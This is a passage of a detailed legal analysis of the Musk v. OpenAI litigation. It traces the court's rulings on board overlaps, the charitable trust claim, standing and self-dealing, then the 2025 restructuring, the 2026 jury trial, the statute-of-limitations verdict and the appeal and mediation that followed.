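The dispute over Hoffman and Templeton was about timing, because both had left OpenAI's board before the November complaint, Templeton only four months before. Musk and xAI responded by citing the "voluntary cessation" rule, under which a defendant cannot escape a lawsuit by stopping the conduct once someone sues, since he could resume it after the case ended. The Supreme Court had applied the rule to overlapping boards in *United States v. W.T. Grant* (1953), where a director resigned just after the government sued.

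Gonzalez Rogers held that the rule did not help Musk and xAI, because it can only prevent a case that was valid when filed from becoming moot. In *Steel Co.* (1998), the Supreme Court had refused to let plaintiffs use it in place of a present or threatened injury at the time of filing. Because both overlaps had ended before Musk and xAI sued over them, she wrote, "There was no claim to moot." Musk had filed his August complaint within a month of Templeton's departure, but it contained no claim about the boards.

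*TRW* was harder to distinguish, because the director there had also resigned before the complaint. The judge said she could not follow it on this point without contradicting later Supreme Court decisions. She did not mention the agencies' filing, which had relied heavily on *TRW*. Both *TRW* and *W.T. Grant* also differed from Musk's case in that the government brought them, and the government, unlike a private plaintiff, does not have to show that it was injured.

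The plaintiffs argued that the board overlaps might return, citing interviews in which Hoffman sounded unhappy about having resigned. The judge found this evidence insufficient.

Her reasoning is less complete on confidential information. Musk's lawyers had argued that Microsoft could still exploit what Hoffman and Templeton learned at OpenAI, and *Steel Co.* leaves open relief for past conduct with "continuing, present adverse effects". The order contains no separate finding on this argument. It was the plaintiffs' best answer to the objection that the conduct was in the past, though they would probably have lost anyway because they had little proof of actual misuse.

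The judge dismissed the board-overlap claim (Count XVI) without deciding whether the overlaps had been lawful. At the hearing she had seemed to doubt that they were, saying there would have been no point in Templeton attending OpenAI's board meetings unless Templeton reported back to Microsoft, "which is why she actually should not be there".

### The conversion

Musk's request to stop the conversion came closest to succeeding. He had to show that his donations had created either a charitable trust or a contract. California courts prefer to find a trust, and they treat a gift as conditional only if the document making it expressly says that the recipient will forfeit the gift if the condition is broken.

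Musk's lawyers cited a 2005 decision that allowed a donor to sue over a $1 million gift to endow a chair at UCLA's medical school. They said the two cases were "in no material way different". But UCLA had accepted the donor's conditions along with the money, whereas Musk had to reconstruct his conditions from emails. His lawyers said he had made his intentions clear "no later than September 20, 2017", by which time he had given about three-quarters of the money listed in the November complaint. For the earlier donations, he had to rely on vaguer emails from 2015 and 2016.

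Gonzalez Rogers thought the emails supported both sides. She rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had sought Musk's donations on these terms, and called the emails "highly suggestive". But there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She concluded that his chances of winning were "a toss-up".

She then considered the other parts of the test, assuming a trust existed. Preventing a breach would serve the public interest, given the charitable purposes in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. The balance of hardships would "certainly" favour Musk, because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, and a short delay would not be unfair to them. She also agreed that using the public's money, by which she meant donors' tax deductions, to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable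 harm".

This last finding is a little odd, because the test concerns harm to the plaintiff, but taxpayers bear the cost of the deductions. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a pseudonymous writer who is not a lawyer, also pointed out that the harm the judge described sounds like a loss of money, which a court can usually repair. The difficulty of undoing a conversion would have been a firmer basis for the finding.

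It is also unclear why the sliding scale did not help Musk, and the order does not address this directly. A toss-up seems to qualify as a "serious question", and the judge had said that the other factors would favour Musk if he was right. The likely explanation is that she considered those factors "derivative of, and dependent on" the existence of a trust. If there was no trust, Musk had no harm or unfairness to offset the doubt about the merits of his claim.

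#### Musk's standing as a donor

OpenAI had also argued that Musk lacked standing to bring the charity claim. In a footnote, Gonzalez Rogers noted that Musk had not been directly affiliated with OpenAI for years, so his standing had to come from an interest in its assets. She accepted him as a settlor, citing the "modern trend" towards letting settlors sue. She limited this conclusion to "purposes of this motion" but refused to dismiss the claim for lack of standing, so it could go to trial.

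The ruling helped Musk, but it depended on his being a settlor, which he was only if his donations had created a trust. The judge had called that question a toss-up.

Delaware's attorney general did not face this difficulty, because she has authority to supervise charities incorporated in the state. In a brief quoted in the same forum post, she told the court that she was reviewing OpenAI's plans herself and would "not hesitate" to act if necessary. She took no position on the injunction. Musk's lawyers replied that she could not protect Musk or xAI, or police Microsoft.

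#### The $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, six days after the hearing, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer from a group of buyers to acquire all its assets for $97.375 billion. Altman replied "no thank you". Meyer (2025) reported in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* that Musk offered to withdraw the bid if OpenAI abandoned its conversion, and that OpenAI formally rejected it the next day.

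OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to admit the letter into evidence. It argued that Musk could hardly oppose any transfer of the charity's assets while trying to buy them himself. His lawyers called the letter "entirely irrelevant". She admitted it, though she did not need it to reach her decision, and said it "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm".

She had a point, since offering to buy the assets concedes that money could compensate for their loss. But the bid does not refute the charity claim, which depended on the terms of Musk's donations years earlier. It fits badly with one of the terms he alleged, that the nonprofit would own the technology it developed. As Meyer noted, the offer also gave the state attorneys general a figure to compare with whatever the nonprofit received in a restructuring.

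### Self-dealing

Musk and Zilis had listed nine deals or plans from which they said Altman stood to gain. The list included a proposed purchase of electricity from Helion Energy, a company in which he had a stake, and the for-profit conversion itself. Gonzalez Rogers examined none of them because she held that neither plaintiff could sue over them. Section 5233 of California's Corporations Code allows a member to bring such a claim in the corporation's name, but both had left OpenAI.

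Their lawyers had argued that former members qualify, since the related section on members' lawsuits requires only that the plaintiff "was a member at the time of the transaction". They also cited *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court let directors of a nonprofit continue a lawsuit after losing their seats. That case offers limited support because those directors had sued while still in office. Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss it. She wrote that past membership was "insufficient as a matter of law" and dismissed the claim (Count XXIII).

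The only remaining route was to get the California attorney general's permission to sue, known as "relator" status. Musk and Zilis had requested it and were still waiting when the judge ruled. According to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), filed on 15 April, the attorney general rejected Musk's application.

### Who won

Gonzalez Rogers ended the order by offering to try the charity claim in autumn 2025, possibly along with the contract claims, if the parties put everything else on hold. Otherwise the full case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028.

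Both sides claimed victory. Toberoff said he was pleased with the early trial date and looked forward to a jury confirming that Altman had accepted Musk's donations knowing they had to benefit the public rather than himself (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*). In a post of 14 March, OpenAI (2025) celebrated the dismissal of "several" of Musk's claims. The judge had dismissed only two of the 26 counts and removed Musk personally from a third, which xAI could still pursue.

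OpenAI also said that no "conversion" was planned, because the nonprofit would survive and own a significant stake in a new public benefit corporation. The dispute was partly about the word "conversion", since the nonprofit could survive and still lose control of the business, which Musk was trying to prevent.

Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, thought Musk had come out ahead. In Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction*, he read the order to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" and "a serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan, but that the judge needed more evidence. The order supports his reading on the trust. He went further than the judge on the flaw, because she never examined the terms of the restructuring and said only what would follow if a trust existed and OpenAI breached it.

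Garrison Lovely's article *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* offers a more optimistic reading from an unnamed former OpenAI employee, who said that the judge's emphasis in denying the injunction was all on standing, and put Musk's chances on the merits at "definitely over 75%" if he established standing. The order does not support this reading. The judge accepted Musk's standing on the charity claim for purposes of the motion, and denied the injunction because she could not tell whether he would win.

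Still, OpenAI had wanted the charity claim dismissed and now faced a trial on it. Michael Dorff, a corporate law specialist at UCLA, called the ruling "a big win" for Musk because a pending trial would make it harder for OpenAI to proceed. That seems right in practice, even though the court had denied every request Musk made.

Musk does not appear to have appealed the denial, though federal law allowed an immediate appeal and the sliding scale gave him at least an arguable ground for one. An appeal might have delayed the early trial that Gonzalez Rogers had just offered him, and on 14 March he and OpenAI jointly proposed holding that trial in December. She later set it for 16 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025).

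## From the ruling to the verdict of May 2026 and its aftermath

Both sides wanted an early trial, and on 4 April 2025 the judge split the case into two phases. The first covered Musk's donations and what OpenAI did with them, and the second was mainly about antitrust. The parties had proposed competing lists of claims for the first phase, and the judge adopted OpenAI's (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*).

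The trial date moved from 16 March 2026 to 30 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026), and then to late April. By then, only three of the 26 claims in the November complaint remained.

| What happened | Claims | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed them in March 2025 | Board overlaps; self-dealing | 2 |
| Judge dismissed them for good on 1 May 2025 | Express contract; aiding fraud; California false advertising; two derivative claims over fiduciary duty | 5 |
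| Judge dismissed them on 1 May 2025 but allowed another attempt, which failed | Duty of good faith; two racketeering claims | 3 |
| Musk gave them up before trial | Implied contract; interference with contract; fraud; constructive fraud | 4 |
| Went to trial in 2026 | Charitable trust; unjust enrichment; aiding breach of fiduciary duty | 3 |
| Left for the second phase | Seven antitrust claims; unfair competition; federal false advertising | 9 |

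### The rulings of May and August 2025

The racketeering claims failed partly because two of the three theories required an injury separate from the alleged wire fraud. The plaintiffs said the fraud had injured Musk and the separate injury was xAI's, but they had not alleged that Musk and xAI were the same. OpenAI had also asked how the misuse of donations from 2018 could have harmed a company that Musk launched in 2023.

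On the third theory, Gonzalez Rogers found that the plaintiffs had not shown how the defendants ran OpenAI through a pattern of crimes. Developing technology and setting up subsidiaries are not crimes. She let them amend this theory, and they filed a second amended complaint on 22 May. She dismissed the racketeering claims again on 12 August for much the same reason, according to the case summaries in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

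Musk did better on fraud, where the judge held that he had described the alleged false promises in enough detail. OpenAI argued that he had sued too late, because Altman had told him about the first for-profit company in 2019. She held that Altman's email did not concern OpenAI, Inc., which was the entity that had allegedly been promised to remain a nonprofit. This reading was generous to Musk, since a donor who learns that a charity has set up a for-profit company has some reason to ask what the charity will keep.

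The judge dismissed the claim of aiding fraud against Microsoft because the alleged false promises ran from 2015 to early 2019, and Microsoft did nothing that might have helped the move to a for-profit until July 2019. The claim of aiding a breach of duty survived because Microsoft could still have helped with a later breach. The judge also dismissed Musk's claim under California's false-advertising law, partly because he had helped to write the public statements of December 2015 that he said had misled him.

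The judge also dismissed the remaining derivative claims, which were the reason Zilis had joined the case. She had already dismissed one of the two counts against Hoffman and Templeton and put the other, for unfair competition, in the second phase, so neither was a defendant at the 2026 trial. All of xAI's claims were also in the second phase.

OpenAI had meanwhile countersued Musk for unfair competition and for interfering with its business prospects. The counterclaims concerned alleged harassment and a "sham" bid, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). In August the judge refused to dismiss them, and they also went into the second phase.

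### The restructuring of October 2025

By late May 2025 OpenAI had dropped its plan to become a fully for-profit enterprise, but Musk continued the lawsuit. OpenAI still intended to turn the business beneath the nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, and in September it signed a non-binding memorandum under which Microsoft could exchange its investments for shares in the new company.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated the plan and did not object. California's attorney general reached a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's sent a letter of non-objection. OpenAI then completed the restructuring, which left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the company.

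Musk asked the judge to exclude the outcome of these reviews, which might have influenced a jury because the attorneys general are the officials chiefly responsible for protecting charities. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to mention that negotiations had taken place, but not what the attorneys general had decided. Nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have cross-examined them. The California memorandum also stated that it had "no impact on any other case".

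### Brockman's notes and the January ruling

In October, OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. A court grants it only if no important fact is in dispute. Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion on 15 January 2026. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) contains the best evidence Musk had obtained, which came from notes Brockman kept in 2017.

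That September, Brockman and Altman had assured Musk they wanted to keep the nonprofit. After a meeting on 6 November, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit with a public purpose. He did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also thought "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

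The notes are much stronger evidence of bad faith than anything in the November complaint, where Musk had to infer it from the timing of later fundraising plans. They are less useful as evidence about the money he had given before that autumn, which was most of the total. They also read as the thoughts of someone undecided, who saw that a particular promise might turn out to be false and was reluctant to make it.

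OpenAI argued again that Musk had no right to sue, this time because much of his money had passed through donor-advised funds. It cited a 2022 decision against a donor who sued such a fund over its fees. The judge thought the cases were different because Musk was suing the charity that received the money, and he had used his right to advise the funds where to send it. She had also found in March 2025 that he could sue as a settlor, but had limited that finding to a single motion. She now confirmed it without that limit.

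The parties also disputed whether Musk had created a trust. A gift to a charity can create one if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had attached two terms to his donations, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it be open source. The judge left the jury to decide whether he had. She compared his donations to a gift to a hospital for medical research, which can create a trust even though hospitals do research anyway. The comparison only partly supports his argument, because the hospital's donor restricts how the hospital spends the money, while Musk's terms would restrict what kind of organisation OpenAI could become.

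Microsoft failed to have the claim that it had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties thrown out. In a March 2018 email, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had asked whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew of Altman's commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could become "a closed, for profit thing". Microsoft did win on the claim of interference with contract, because Musk had chosen in October to pursue unjust enrichment instead of an implied contract and conceded that the interference claim could not survive without an implied contract.

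On 24 April, three days before the trial, the judge let Musk drop fraud and constructive fraud as well, according to *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Mealey's, 2026). This is surprising because Brockman's notes seemed best suited to proving fraud. The trust claim, however, did not require Musk to have been deceived. To win on fraud he also had to show that he believed the reassurances, and he had testified that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled".

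A day later Musk contacted Brockman to see whether OpenAI would settle. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. According to a court filing described in Reuters' *Musk sought settlement with OpenAI before Oakland trial, filing shows* (2026), Musk replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America".

### The trial

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk was the first witness, and his lawyers relied on messages from 2015 in which Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." Weeks later Altman told him that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The exchange helped Musk's case on the early donations because it connected the money to the form of the organisation before he had given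 any, although asking to discuss governance is not the same as making it a condition of the donations.

His lawyers also showed how much the defendants stood to gain. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Altman had holdings worth more than $1.65 billion in companies that had made deals with OpenAI, such as Helion Energy. Musk could no longer sue over those deals, but he could use them as evidence that Altman was not serving the charity. Former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley testified about why they had dismissed Altman in 2023.

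OpenAI's witnesses said that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding the lab when he did not get it, and sued only after starting a competitor. Altman told the jury that he felt Musk "had abandoned us", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The defence argued that Musk's donations came without specific terms, and pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business, worth roughly $200 billion, made it one of the best-funded charities in the world.

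Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, answered by comparing OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The analogy is partly fair, because a charity can be very rich and still have lost what donors gave it money to run. But OpenAI could reply that it would have had very little to sell without outside investors.

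The safety allegations that filled much of the November complaint hardly featured in the trial. Beforehand, the judge agreed to let Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testify about AI's power, its risks and the incentives to build it, but not about possible catastrophe. During the trial she repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about safety. She told the lawyers that the "entire trial is a gigantic irony", since Musk was building a for-profit AI company himself.

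#### The $134 billion

Musk wanted Altman removed from OpenAI's board and any damages paid to its charitable arm. Those remedies fit a charity claim better than the damages he had sought for himself in November 2024. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. That is about 3,500 times the $38 million Musk gave.

Wazzan estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value, based partly on Musk's share of the funding before he left in 2018. Most of the money that built the later products came from Microsoft and other investors, so it is hard to see why Musk's share of the early funding should determine his share of the value in 2026. The defendants asked the judge to exclude the estimate and accused Wazzan of double-counting Microsoft's stake. The judge allowed Wazzan's testimony, but said the question was whether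 his method was reliable enough to hear, not whether she agreed with it.

### Why Musk was too late

A statute of limitations sets the deadline for bringing a claim. According to FindLaw, the period is three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. In California, the period may start only when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. A plaintiff who ignores clear warnings can thus miss the deadline without learning the full story.

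In her January ruling on fraud, which also has a three-year limit, Gonzalez Rogers counted back from the August 2024 federal complaint to August 2021. The same method gives 5 August 2021 for the trust claim and 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment. Musk first sued Microsoft on 14 November 2024, so a three-year limit on the claim against it would reach back only to November 2021, unless the court treated the amendment as part of the August filing.

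The withdrawn state-court suit probably made no difference. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* gave February 2024 as the date Musk sued, but that was the earlier case, in which he had not claimed breach of charitable trust. Counting from it would have moved the three-year cut-off to the end of February 2021. OpenAI's main evidence about what Musk knew was older still:

- In 2017 he began to suspect that he was being swindled, by his own account, and stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million.
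- On 31 August 2018 Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit partnership. He did not reply.
- In March 2019 he responded to news of the partnership by disclaiming any financial interest in it.
- In July 2019 Microsoft publicly announced that it was investing $1 billion.
- In September 2020 he wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk said he realised what had happened only in late 2022 or 2023, around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him little. This argument has some force, because Altman had assured him in 2019 that investors knew "they should never expect a profit", and there was no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was or that the nonprofit had handed over substantially all its intellectual property. Musk also argued that the breach was not complete until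 the 2023 deal, which he said removed the profit caps.

The judge had twice declined to decide the question before trial because it depended on disputed facts. Musk's 2020 comment about Microsoft was probably the hardest evidence for him to explain away. He made it almost a year before the cut-off for the trust claim, and it resembles the accusation he later made in court. He may not have known the details by then, but he had good reason to look for them.

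### The verdict

The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 on the morning of 18 May and finished at 10:23, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. They found unanimously that Musk had sued too late on both the trust and unjust enrichment claims. Wazzan had been testifying to the judge about remedies for an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce that there was a verdict.

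The jury's verdict was advisory and did not bind the court, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

She added that plenty of evidence supported the jury's finding, and that she had therefore been ready to dismiss Musk's claims "on the spot". Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* mistakenly reported that she had threatened to dismiss an appeal, which would go to the Ninth Circuit.

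The jurors answered only the questions about timing, as the verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether anyone had breached it. They also did not rule on OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", the argument that Musk's own misconduct should bar him from relief. OpenAI said he had tried to hire away its staff to build a rival.

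Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called it "a substantive one" and said it showed that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Savitt was right that the jury had to reject Musk's account of what he knew and when, or at least of what he should have known, but its finding that Musk sued late did not establish why he waited.

### The appeal and the second phase

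Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He also called Gonzalez Rogers an "activist" judge who had used the jury "as a fig leaf", according to *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. An appeal on the facts would be difficult, because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings about what someone knew. Musk would have a better chance if he could show a legal mistake, such as an error in the judge's instructions to the jury on how to decide when the time limit for suing began.

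The unfinished second phase complicates the timing of any appeal. In federal court, the losing side must usually wait for a final judgment on every claim before appealing, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them. The judge had promised a short written ruling on the dismissal, but the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still unresolved.

After the trial, the judge remarked that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry", and Swift (2026) thought the testimony about that competition would not make the antitrust claims any easier to prove. On 1 July 2026 the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the talks would cover the antitrust claims, any counterclaims and everything else that had not reached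 final judgment.
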